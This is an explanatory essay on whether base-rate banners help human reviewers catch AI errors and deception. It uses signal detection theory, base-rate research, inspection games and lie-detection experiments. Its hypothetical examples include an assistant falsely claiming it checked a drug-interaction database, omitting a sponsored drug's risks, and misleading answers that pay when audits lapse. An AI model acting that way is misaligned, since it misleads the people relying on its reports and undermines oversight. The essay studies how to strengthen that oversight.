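# Does base-rate information help people detect AI deception and errors?

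## The question and the concepts it needs

A base rate, or prevalence, is the share of items in a stream that are false, faked or deceptive. A reviewer is anyone who judges whether an output or statement is sound. For example, a reviewer at a pharmacy might check an AI assistant's answers before the staff act on them. If a banner on her screen reads "5% of this assistant's answers are wrong", she has base-rate information, and the base rate is 5%.

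The banner could change the reviewer's opinion of the assistant and how readily she flags a doubtful answer. She might also spend more or less time on each answer, or stop checking altogether. But the banner shows the same 5% above correct and wrong answers, so anything she learns about a particular answer has to come from somewhere else.

Laws and guidelines in many countries rely on people to oversee AI in high-risk settings. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that such oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add that the overseer needs "epistemic access", meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. An error rate seems to add to that knowledge. Sterz and colleagues also describe automation bias, the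 habit of accepting a system's output instead of checking it. They note that it is especially likely with reliable systems, because people then rationally turn their attention to other tasks. A reviewer who reads "5% wrong" as "95% right" might also check less carefully, but this is a conjecture, since their paper is conceptual and doesn't test error-rate banners.

### Four kinds of statistical information

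The banner gives the reviewer a stated base rate, a single number that applies equally to every answer in the stream.

The pharmacy could instead show a separate rate for each category or source. For example, 12% of the assistant's answers about children's doses might be wrong, but only 2% of its answers about storage. The rate is the same for every answer within a category but differs between categories, so the reviewer can use it to decide which answers to check more carefully.

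A particular claim also has its own odds of being true, regardless of who makes it. If manufacturers recall one product in a thousand in a typical month, the assistant's claim that a manufacturer recalled a certain tablet last month starts out improbable. These odds come from facts about medicines, not from the assistant's track record.

Lastly, a detector program or the assistant itself might attach a score to an individual item, such as a 70% chance that this answer is wrong. Unlike the stream-wide rate, category rates, claim odds and item scores can all serve as item-specific cues, meaning information that differs from item to item.

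A reviewer can also learn a base rate from experience, without a banner. If she checks answers for a month and finds out afterwards which ones were wrong, the share of wrong answers among those she checked is her experienced base rate. It may differ from the stated rate because the assistant has changed since someone measured the 5%, or because she gets harder questions.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, distinguished three ingredients of a statistical prediction: prior information such as base rates, specific evidence about the case, and the expected accuracy of the prediction. The common phrase "right 95% of the time" can refer to either the first or the third. It gives the base rate of errors when it describes the assistant whose answers are under review, but it indicates how far to trust the score when it describes a detector that scores those answers.

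### What counts as better detection

A reviewer checks 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong. A wrong answer that she flags is a hit, and a wrong answer that she passes is a miss. A correct answer that she flags is a false alarm. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 answers that she judges correctly, and precision is the share of her flagged answers that are wrong.

Hits alone are a poor measure, since a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, deals with this by separating two things. It treats each answer as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that the answer is wrong. Wrong answers give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reviewer flags an answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread: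 how well she tells bad from good, apart from any general readiness to flag. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold, or how much evidence she requires. As the National Academies explain, older estimates of perceptual thresholds mixed the two up, and separating them takes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper that applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas, which assume that both distributions have the same spread:

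$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. A reviewer who flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones has z-values of 0.25 and −1.28, so her d′ is about 1.5 and her c about 0.5. A positive c means that she is reluctant to flag. (People who judge statements often lean that way, a tendency known as truth bias.)

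The table uses invented counts to show what five reviewers might do with the same 1,000 answers.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct answers passed | Accuracy | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 20 | 95 | 855 | 88.5% | 24% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Readier to flag | 40 | 10 | 232 | 718 | 75.8% | 15% | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| More reluctant to flag | 20 | 30 | 35 | 915 | 93.5% | 36% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
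| More sensitive and readier to flag | 45 | 5 | 190 | 760 | 80.5% | 19% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95.0% | none | none | none |

The reviewer with the highest accuracy catches no wrong answers. She passes everything, which is right 95% of the time when only 5% of answers are wrong, so a banner could raise a reviewer's accuracy just by persuading her to stop flagging. The starting reviewer, the readier one and the more reluctant one all have the same sensitivity but different thresholds for flagging. Lowering the threshold increases hits but reduces accuracy and precision, and raising it does the reverse. The more sensitive reviewer is better at telling wrong answers from right ones, but she scores below the starting reviewer on both accuracy and precision because she also flags more freely. Whether her 15 extra hits are worth 95 extra false alarms depends on how harmful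 a wrong dose is and how burdensome a needless check is. Given both of those and the base rate, the theory also yields a best threshold.

An overseer can have high sensitivity but very low precision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that oversee AI recommendations, illustrates its measures with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.1, as good as the best reviewer in the table. But if 5% of recommendations were wrong, an overseer with those rates would reject about 600 in every 1,000 to catch 49 or 50 bad ones, a precision of about 8%. The paper also counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer names the actual fault, because a generally suspicious overseer will hit some errors by accident.

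Research on fake news shows how easily people mistake a shift in criterion for better detection. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined studies that used comparable true and fake items, and found that the games made players call more items false, including true ones, without improving discrimination. In a test with only fake news, this would have looked like an improvement. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that the games can improve discernment when players also practise with feedback.

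Studies differ in which response they treat as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice from an AI as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham call players "more conservative" when they say "false" more often, but in the terms of the table above, such players would be more willing to flag.

### Error and deception

An AI error is a false output. AI deception is an output that systematically induces a false belief and serves some objective of the system or its operator.

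Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes that it checked a database of drug interactions and found no conflict, when it never opened the database. It may have produced a plausible sentence that happens to be false. Or its training may have rewarded reports of completed checks, so it now produces them whenever they are likely to win approval. The reviewer sees the same sentence either way. She could learn from a log of database queries that the sentence is false, but not why the assistant wrote it. To learn why, she would need to know how the system behaves over many cases and what the false reports achieve, which she can't learn by judging one answer at a time.

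An assistant can also deceive without making false statements. It may accurately list a sponsored drug's benefits but leave out its main risk, and a banner that counts wrong answers would miss this. Deception can also be concentrated in one topic. If a tenth of all questions concern the sponsor's products, and half of the answers to those questions and no others are misleading, then 5% of all answers are misleading. The overall rate would be the same if the misleading answers were spread randomly across topics, but a separate rate for questions about the sponsor's products would reveal the pattern.

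So a measured error rate can't be used as a deception rate, and researchers have to define both error and deception before they can measure either. Langer and colleagues face a similar problem with unfairness, which they count as "error" along with inaccuracy, because a study of how well people detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. A standard for deception would have to cover both the belief an output induces and the objective it serves.

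### When people ignore a stated rate

All of this assumes that the reviewer takes in the 5% figure and uses it. Psychologists have debated for half a century whether people do.

In the best-known experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a description belongs to an engineer equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. That ratio should have been the same for both groups, so for every description the second group's odds should have been about 5.4 times the first group's, which is (7/3)/(3/7). If the first group gave a man a 50%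 chance of being an engineer, the second should have given him about 84%. The average estimates were actually 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

When people knew nothing about a man, they correctly used the base rate and answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group. But when they read a description written to be useless, of a married, able and well-liked man of 30, they ignored the base rate, and the median answer in both groups was 50%. A reviewer of AI outputs always has a specific answer in front of her, and its fluent prose may be as poor a guide to its truth as that description was to the man's job.

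Telling people how accurate predictions usually are didn't help either in another of their studies, where participants read sketches of schoolboys and ranked fields by how likely each boy was to later be a graduate student in them. The researchers told some participants that students like themselves got such predictions right about 55% of the time, and told others 27%. Those given the lower figure were less confident (a mean of 0.56, against 0.70), but their rankings were no closer to the base rates. An accuracy figure can therefore change people's confidence without changing their decisions.

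Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, thought that psychologists had overstated the result. He read the literature, including work on the engineer–lawyer problem, as showing that people almost always use base rates to some degree. The five-point difference was statistically significant, so "ignored" is too strong even for the original experiment, though Kahneman and Tversky were surely right that the difference was far too small. Koehler found that people give base rates more weight when they learn them implicitly, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the rates are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the case. It also matters whether people accept that the case is a random draw from the group, which Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, considered crucial to the engineer–lawyer problem. The pharmacy reviewer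 may have good reason to doubt that her case is a random draw if she doesn't know which answers the 5% came from.

The format of the numbers also matters. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used a problem about breast screening in which 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and about 9.6% of women without it. The problem asks how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. The answer is 7.8%, but in an earlier study they cite, 95 of 100 physicians estimated between 70% and 80%. They then restated the problem in natural frequencies, the counts a person would get by observing cases one by one. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. The answer is then 8 out of 103, and nobody needs to look up the base rate because the counts already include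 it.

Over 15 problems of this sort, 60 students reasoned their way to the correct answer in 46% to 50% of cases with natural frequencies, against 16% to 28% with probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians did about as well, with 46% correct when they saw frequencies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), a meta-analysis of twenty years of such research, found lower success rates. As Krauss and his co-authors summarise it, 24% of people succeeded with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, so about three in four still got the wrong answer even with frequencies. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that the benefit went mainly to those who were already good with numbers. Pighin (2016) repeated one earlier experiment online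 and attributed its reported benefit to how the original had scored the answers.

Rewriting the pharmacy's "5%" as "5 in every 100" would probably help little. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's theory predicts no gain from relative frequencies, because the arithmetic is as hard as with percentages. A banner in natural frequencies would need the joint counts: of the last 1,000 answers, 50 were wrong, and reviewers flagged 30 of those and 95 of the correct ones. The reviewer could then work out that 30 of the 125 flags were right. That would help her judge how likely a flag is to be right, but not find the 20 wrong answers that reviewers didn't flag.

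## What theory says a base rate can and cannot do

The pharmacy reviewer has the 5% on her banner and some impression of the answer in front of her. Signal detection theory specifies how she should combine the two, with the 5% as one of her prior beliefs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring AI systems as this kind of task, in which the overseer looks for cues of a fault and interprets them in light of her prior beliefs and how serious she considers different mistakes.

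### The best threshold

Let x be the strength of the reviewer's evidence that an answer is wrong. In the equal-variance model, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −d′/2 for correct answers and +d′/2 for wrong ones. The neutral criterion is a threshold at the midpoint, zero, where the evidence fits a correct answer and a wrong one equally well.

At any other point, the likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong answer equals e raised to the power d′x. If p is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

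$$\text{odds that the answer is wrong} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{d'x}$$

The reviewer should flag the answer if passing it would cost more, on average, than flagging it. Let C_miss be the cost of passing a wrong answer and C_FA the cost of flagging a correct one, each compared with the right decision. Passing is the more expensive choice whenever the odds above exceed C_FA/C_miss. Solving for x gives the best threshold, c*:

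$$\ln\beta = \ln\frac{1-p}{p} + \ln\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}, \qquad c^{*} = \frac{\ln\beta}{d'}$$

Here β is the likelihood ratio at which she should start to flag. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the same result in terms of rewards. One can also derive it without Bayes' rule. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, write out the expected value of a threshold from the base rate, the payoffs, and the probabilities of hits and false alarms. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* finds the best threshold by setting the derivative of expected reward to zero. This threshold lies where the two bell curves cross after each is scaled by how often its category occurs and by the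 reward for a correct decision about it. With 5% wrong answers and equal payoffs, the curve for correct answers is 19 times as large as the other, so they cross far out on the "wrong" side.

Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a threshold is optimal only for a stated goal. The pharmacy's banner gives p but not how bad each mistake is. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the second logarithm is zero and the formula gives the threshold that maximises accuracy.

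### One thousand answers at 5%

Take 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer whose d′ is 1. The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.94 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% | 95% |
| 5 times | 1.34 | 10 | 32 | 24% | 93% |
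| 19 times | 0 | 35 | 293 | 11% | 69% |
| 100 times | −1.66 | 49 | 833 | 6% | 17% |

Suppose the reviewer treats both mistakes as equally bad and, before she sees the banner, assumes that about half the answers are wrong, so she uses the neutral criterion. In a thousand answers, she catches about 35 of the 50 errors and raises about 293 false alarms, so her precision is about 10.5% and her accuracy 69%. Then she reads the banner, which is true, believes it and follows the formula exactly. Her threshold moves to 2.94 and her accuracy rises to 95%, but she now catches fewer than one of the 50 errors on average. Passing every answer unread would give her 95.00%, so her judgement adds only about 0.01 percentage points.

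But if a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the two logarithms cancel and the neutral criterion is best again. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the neutral criterion loses about 586 units per thousand answers, half from misses and half from false alarms. The threshold that maximises accuracy loses about 943, hardly better than the 950 lost by flagging nothing. So if a pharmacy displays an error rate without saying how bad a miss is, reviewers have to guess half of the formula. Telling them to "be as accurate as possible" would be a poor substitute for that information.

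The threshold is so extreme here because the reviewer isn't very good at detecting errors. Maniscalco and colleagues point out that unequal base rates push the best threshold to extremes when d′ is small, and that it moves back towards the midpoint as d′ grows. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 would maximise accuracy with a threshold of 1.47, catching about 16 errors with 6 false alarms.

People probably wouldn't shift their criterion as far as the formula requires. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) describes a common tendency to stop between the neutral criterion and the best one. It reanalyses an experiment in which participants earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as a low one. The best criterion was −0.4, but the average was −0.13 in the control group and 0.05 among participants with low mood or anxiety. *Reconciling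 Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reports from earlier human experiments that people get closer to the best criterion when base rates change than when rewards do, though they often still don't shift it far enough.

This failing could help the pharmacy. If the reviewer moved only halfway, to 1.47, she would catch about 8 errors and raise 23 false alarms, and her accuracy would be 93.5%. She would lose 1.5 percentage points of accuracy but spare about eight patients a wrong answer.

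### Why the rate leaves sensitivity alone

In the model, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold c:

$$z(H) = \frac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(FA) = -\frac{d'}{2} - c$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and c drops out. A base rate affects the reviewer's decisions only through c, so it can't affect her sensitivity. To miss fewer errors without raising more false alarms, she would need a higher d′. At the neutral criterion, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 catches 35 errors and raises 293 false alarms, while one with a d′ of 2 catches 42 errors and raises 151 false alarms.

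The logarithm of the odds makes the reason plainer. *Do People Take Stimulus Correlations into Account in Visual Search?* writes the general rule as a sum, which for the reviewer comes to

$$\ln(\text{odds that the answer is wrong}) = d'x + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a 5% base rate, the last term is −2.94 for every answer in the stream, so it makes them all less suspicious by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests this property by asking language models to judge whether texts are human or AI-written, with a prompt stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts come from an AI. An ideal judge who went from the 20% prompt to the 80% prompt would raise each text's log-odds of being AI-written by 2.77, the natural logarithm of 16, so the stated rate should shift the models' bias without changing their sensitivity.

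This matters most when the pharmacy can recheck only a fixed number of answers. If a pharmacist rechecks the 100 answers that the reviewer finds most suspicious, those will contain about 18 of the 50 errors. They will be the same 100 answers whether the banner shows 1%, 5% or 20%.

This argument assumes that the base rate is the same for all answers and that the reviewer's evidence about an answer doesn't depend on the rate she has been told. It doesn't require bell curves of equal width. Wrong answers may well vary more than correct ones, since some are glaring and others subtle, and then a single threshold on her impression may no longer be the best rule. But the base rate would still add the same constant to every answer's log-odds.

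### Why category rates are different

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 answers are about storage, with 1% wrong, and the other 500 are about doses, with 9% wrong. That makes 5 storage errors and 45 dose errors, so the overall error rate is still 5%. The pharmacy can pay to check 500 answers, and a check always exposes an error if there is one.

If the checkers know only the overall rate, they have no reason to check one answer rather than another, and a random 500 will contain 25 errors on average. If they know the category rates, they can check all the dose answers and find 45 errors, even though they are no better at judging each answer. Less reliable checks would reduce both results in proportion, so checkers who notice four errors in five would find 36 with the category rates and 20 without them. The advantage disappears if the two categories have the same error rate or if the pharmacy can check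 everything.

Category rates also help a reviewer who has to rely on her own imperfect judgement. The constant in her log-odds is now −4.60 for a storage answer and −2.31 for a dose answer, so the rates change how she ranks answers by suspicion. With a d′ of 1 and a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, her best threshold is 1.65 for storage answers and −0.63 for dose answers. She catches about 40 errors with 259 false alarms, compared with 35 and 293 under the single threshold. She could never improve both figures by moving one threshold. The total harm from misses and false alarms falls from 586 units to about 453, and the 100 most suspicious answers now contain about 23 errors instead of 18.

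Her d′ within each category is still 1, but she discriminates better over the whole stream because the category is itself evidence, and the overall rate had averaged it away. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies the same logic to a person who works with an automatic alarm. It replaces the overall probability of a signal with the probability given an alert, or given no alert, which produces a separate criterion for each case. The odds of a particular claim or a detector's score would work the same way, with a different constant for each value.

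A category rate still can't show which 45 of the 500 dose answers are wrong, and checkers who look only at doses will miss all 5 storage errors.

### When the stated rate changes how hard people look

The derivation takes d′ as given. But when a reviewer has many answers to check and limited time, d′ depends partly on how long she spends on each one, and a stated base rate may well influence that time.

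Suppose a full check takes five minutes and always exposes an error, and the pharmacy considers a caught error worth an hour of a reviewer's time. Checking an answer is then worthwhile if the base rate is above 5/60, or 8.3%. A reviewer who expected one answer in ten to be wrong would check them all. If she then reads that the rate is 5%, she can reasonably stop. She now judges answers at a glance, and her d′ falls. This is a rational version of the drift of attention that Sterz and colleagues associate with reliable systems. A banner that read "10%" could have the opposite effect on a reviewer who had assumed that errors were rare. A reviewer given a separate rate for each category would check the dose answers, where the rate is 9%, and skip the storage answers.

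Experiments on perception have mostly found that expectation shifts the criterion rather than changing sensitivity. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, Bang and Rahnev (2017) asked people to judge the average orientation of a series of striped patches, and gave them a cue about what to expect either before or after the patches. Only the earlier cue could change how people perceived the patches, but the two cues didn't differ in their effect on sensitivity (d′), and the later cue moved the criterion more. *Attentional gain is modulated by probabilistic feature expectations* also found no difference in sensitivity between predicted and unpredicted stimuli, in a design that varied spatial attention separately from expectation. The paper cites a suggestion that earlier reports of such differences came from shifts of attention.

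*Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure* reports that cues about probability affect how people process the stimulus itself as they do more of the task. But this bias favours whatever people expect, and doesn't necessarily make them better at telling two things apart.

*Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making* reports the clearest change in sensitivity. People in the experiment could expect higher rewards on one side of a display than on the other. Their d′ was higher on the higher-reward side, by 0.43 at one location and 0.60 at the other, compared with overall averages of about 0.7. Their criteria didn't change measurably. The experiment varied rewards, not base rates, so it bears on the pharmacy only by analogy. The analogy suggests that category rates, which give the reviewer somewhere to direct her attention,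 would be more useful than a banner that applies equally to everything. But all of these tasks used simple stimuli, so we can't tell from them what happens when a reviewer decides whether to spend five seconds or five minutes on an answer.

### When the stated rate is wrong

An incorrect rate moves the threshold as effectively as a correct one. Suppose the banner shows 1% when 5% of answers are wrong, perhaps because someone measured the rate on easier questions. The reviewer's threshold will be too high by the logarithm of the ratio between the true and stated odds, divided by d′, which is 1.65 when d′ is 1.

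If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, she should use the neutral criterion. The false banner moves her criterion to 1.65, where she catches 6 errors rather than 35. Counting each false alarm as one unit, her loss per thousand answers rises from 586 units to about 846. Overstating the rate does similar damage. A banner that reads 20% would make her flag 49 of the 50 errors along with 812 correct answers, for a loss of about 831 units.

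With the same figures, learning the stream-wide rate could reduce the harm from a reviewer's mistakes by at most almost a third. She would get this benefit if she had wrongly believed the rate was 1%, learned it was 5%, and flagged more as a result. If she cared only about accuracy, she would gain almost nothing, because she would flag next to nothing at either rate. Errors in the rate also matter less to a reviewer who is good at the task. With a d′ of 2, the false 1% would shift her threshold only half as much.

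### When the system responds to review

So far p has been a fixed property of the assistant, like the share of defective bolts in a crate, but it may depend on how the reviewer behaves. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents such games as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal violations.

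Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model AI oversight along these lines. A "solver" produces answers and gains Ω from a misleading one. An "auditor" checks a share q of the answers. An audit that exposes a misleading answer leaves the solver worse off by r_A − r_M than if it had answered properly. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a misleading answer, pays r_audit for each audit, and pays a further r_fp for a false positive. If the auditor never checks, misleading answers pay. If answers are often misleading, checking pays. If the auditor always checks, misleading answers stop paying, and then checking does too. No fixed pair of policies is stable, and the only equilibrium is a mixture. Written in terms of the share p of misleading answers, it is

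$$p^{*} = \frac{r_{audit} + r_{fp}}{r_{catch} + r_{fp}}, \qquad q^{*} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

With the pharmacy's figures, an audit takes 5 minutes, a caught error is worth 60 minutes, and false positives carry no extra penalty. The equilibrium share of misleading answers is then 8.3%, the rate at which the reviewer is indifferent between checking and not checking. If the assistant's penalty for exposure is four times its gain from a misleading answer, the equilibrium audit rate is 25%. Doubling that penalty halves the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves the share of misleading answers at 8.3%. Halving the audit time would reduce that share to 4.2%.

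In such a game, a banner goes out of date because people act on it. A reviewer who reads "5%" decides that checking isn't worthwhile and stops, which makes misleading answers advantageous again. Agarwal and colleagues add that learning systems don't generally settle into the equilibrium, so the rates of checking and misleading answers could both keep changing.

How far this applies depends on whether anything in the system adapts. Agarwal and colleagues speak of incentives only when they mean training signals that make a behaviour more likely. They trained a small coding model and an auditor together, continually adjusting the rewards of both, and hallucinations on programming benchmarks fell by up to 52%. This supports the idea that error rates respond to oversight during training. An assistant with fixed weights won't start to mislead because one pharmacist has stopped checking. However,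 its operator might retrain it on her approvals, or change its instructions once nobody is checking.

One remedy is to make the amount of checking independent of the displayed rate. Avenhaus and colleagues discuss inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. If the pharmacy made a binding promise to audit 30% of answers, which is above the critical 25%, misleading answers would no longer be advantageous. The pharmacy would have to keep that promise even when the measured rate fell close to zero and every audit seemed a waste of time.

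Adaptation also complicates the case for category rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and notices 80% of the deficiencies in those inspected. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given deficient control in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The book recommends concentrating inspections where deficiencies are likely, which is good advice as long as the deficiencies stay where they are. If the pharmacy uses all 500 checks on dose answers and the errors move to storage, it will find none. Random checks find 25 of the 50 errors on average, wherever they are. With 400 checks on doses and 100 on storage, the pharmacy would find 37 errors if the old pattern held and 10 if every error had moved.

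## Experiments on human lies with known or stated base rates

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which people judge whether a speaker is lying. Usually half of the statements are lies, and the judge has little evidence except the speaker's words and manner. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis combined more than 200 of these studies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* (Schindler and Reinhard, 2015) summarises its finding that people without special training judged 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

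They also called about 57% of the statements true. This truth bias raises accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies, which explains why they judged 61% of truths correctly but only 47% of lies. If calling a statement a lie counts as flagging it, the hit rate is 47% and the false-alarm rate is 39%. That gives a d′ of about 0.2, far below the pharmacy reviewer's 1, and a criterion of about 0.18. Both estimates are rough because they come from pooled averages.

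Levine's overview of his research, *Deception and Deception Detection*, suggests that people beat chance at detecting lies only because a few speakers are obviously bad liars. Most people lie well, and how honest someone seems has little to do with whether they are telling the truth.

Schindler and Reinhard attribute the direction of the bias to the consequences of the two mistakes, which also appear in the formula for the best threshold. Wrongly calling a friend a liar can end the friendship, whereas a police officer may think it worse to believe a liar. In experiments, teachers show truth bias, but police officers and prisoners tend to answer "lie". Changing these consequences can change how many lies people catch, but Schindler and Reinhard stress that this has nothing to do with people's ability to tell lies from truths.

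### Why accuracy rises with the share of truths

Because people do better on truths than on lies, their accuracy depends on how many of each they see. Park and Levine put this into a formula in 2001:

$$\text{accuracy} = (\text{truth accuracy} \times \text{share of truths}) + (\text{lie accuracy} \times \text{share of lies})$$

With the averages from Bond and DePaulo, someone who judged 100 statements would get these results:

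| Share of truths | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.6% | 4.7 of 10 | 35.1 of 90 | 12% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 23.5 of 50 | 19.5 of 50 | 55% |
| 10% | 48.4% | 42.3 of 90 | 3.9 of 10 | 92% |

The judge treats each statement the same way in all three rows, so her d′ stays at 0.2. Her accuracy is higher in the top row only because more of the statements are true, and she judges 61% of truths correctly but only 47% of lies. Every extra 10 points of truths add 1.4 points of accuracy, a tenth of the gap between those two rates. If she leaned towards "lie", as many police officers do, her accuracy would fall as the share of truths rose. Her precision, the share of her accusations that are correct, falls as truths become more common, and is only 12% when 90% of statements are true. At that base rate, someone who believed every statement would be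 30 points more accurate than her but would detect no lies.

Levine and three colleagues tested the formula in 2006 and found that accuracy did rise in a straight line with the share of truths. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to live interaction in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. The straight-line effect appeared in all three, with an average correlation of .61. It held whether the judges took part in the conversation or only observed it, whether or not they already knew the speaker, and whether they had previously encountered truths or lies.

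Levine and colleagues call this an increase in correct "truth–lie discrimination", but it is an increase in the share of correct judgments, which doesn't measure sensitivity. The formula accounts for the rise without any gain in skill.

The straight line also suggests that the judges adapted little to the proportion of lies they encountered. The formula gives a straight line only if accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies stay the same at every base rate. If judges had noticed that nearly everyone was honest, or that nearly everyone was lying, and had adjusted their threshold for calling a statement a lie, they would have been most accurate at the two extremes, and the line would have curved upwards at both ends.

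Levine concludes that accuracy at one base rate doesn't carry over to another. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, describes an even split of truths and lies as ubiquitous in this research. The 54% accuracy figure therefore partly reflects the proportion of lies that experimenters choose. If only 5% of statements were lies, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time and still miss more than half of the lies.

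### Telling people how many speakers lie

Levine's experiments changed the actual mix of true and false statements, whereas the pharmacy's banner changes only what a reviewer believes about that mix. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, describe their study as the first test of how such beliefs affect truth bias. They told raters that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be truthful. As each speaker talked, the raters indicated from moment to moment whether they thought the speaker was lying. At the end, they gave a final judgment and said how confident they were.

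Street's doctoral thesis, *Lie Detection* (2013), gives detailed results for an experiment with this design. The 83 raters, all psychology students, watched people describe a visit to a holiday destination. Each speaker gave one true and one false account, and the raters saw only one of the two. The instructions also stated the rate in words. The 20% group, for example, read that most people lied. Half of the accounts were false in every group, so only the 50% group had correct information.

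The stated rate had an early influence. Averaged over the length of a statement, the 20% group leaned towards "true" 43% of the time, the 50% group 53%, and the 80% group 60%. But all the raters became more inclined to believe a speaker as he went on. By the final judgment, the 20% group no longer showed a lie bias, and it called 48% of the statements true, compared with 55% and 72% in the other two groups. The final judgments break down as follows:

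| Stated share of truthful speakers | Truths believed | Lies caught | Accuracy | Sensitivity (A′) | Bias (B″D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 59% | 57% | .61 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 67% | 58% | 62% | .69 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 79% | 34% | 56% | .62 | 0.70 |

Street measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′ that equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and bias with B″D, which is zero for a neutral rater and positive for one with a truth bias. Bias differed greatly between the groups. Sensitivity didn't differ significantly in the overall test (p = .119), although Street marks the 50% group's score as higher than the other two in the table. There is no sign that expecting mostly lies made raters better at recognising them, but with only 26 to 30 raters in a group, the experiment can't rule out a small benefit from correct information or a small harm from false information.

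Raters in the 20% group, who had read that four in five speakers would lie, caught 59% of the lies, about the same as the 50% group's 58%. But they believed honest speakers less often, 55% of the time compared with 67%. Raters who expected mostly honest speakers caught only 34% of the lies, so reassurance affected lie detection more than the warning did.

The Park–Levine formula can be used to estimate how accurate the groups would have been if the stated rates had been true, assuming that the raters would have responded to truths and lies as they did in the experiment. If 80% of the speakers had been truthful, the 80% group would have scored 70% and the 50% group 65%. Correct reassurance would therefore have added about five points of accuracy, but the 80% group would have caught about two-fifths fewer lies than the 50% group. If 80% of the speakers had lied, the 20% group would have scored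 58% and the 50% group 60%. A correct warning therefore wouldn't have raised accuracy, although anyone who called every statement a lie would have scored 80%.

These raters moved their thresholds far less than the optimal-threshold formula requires. Their group averages imply a d′ of about 0.35 to 0.65. With sensitivity that low, raters who believed the stated rate and wanted only to be accurate should have called almost everything a lie in the 20% group and almost everything true in the 80% group.

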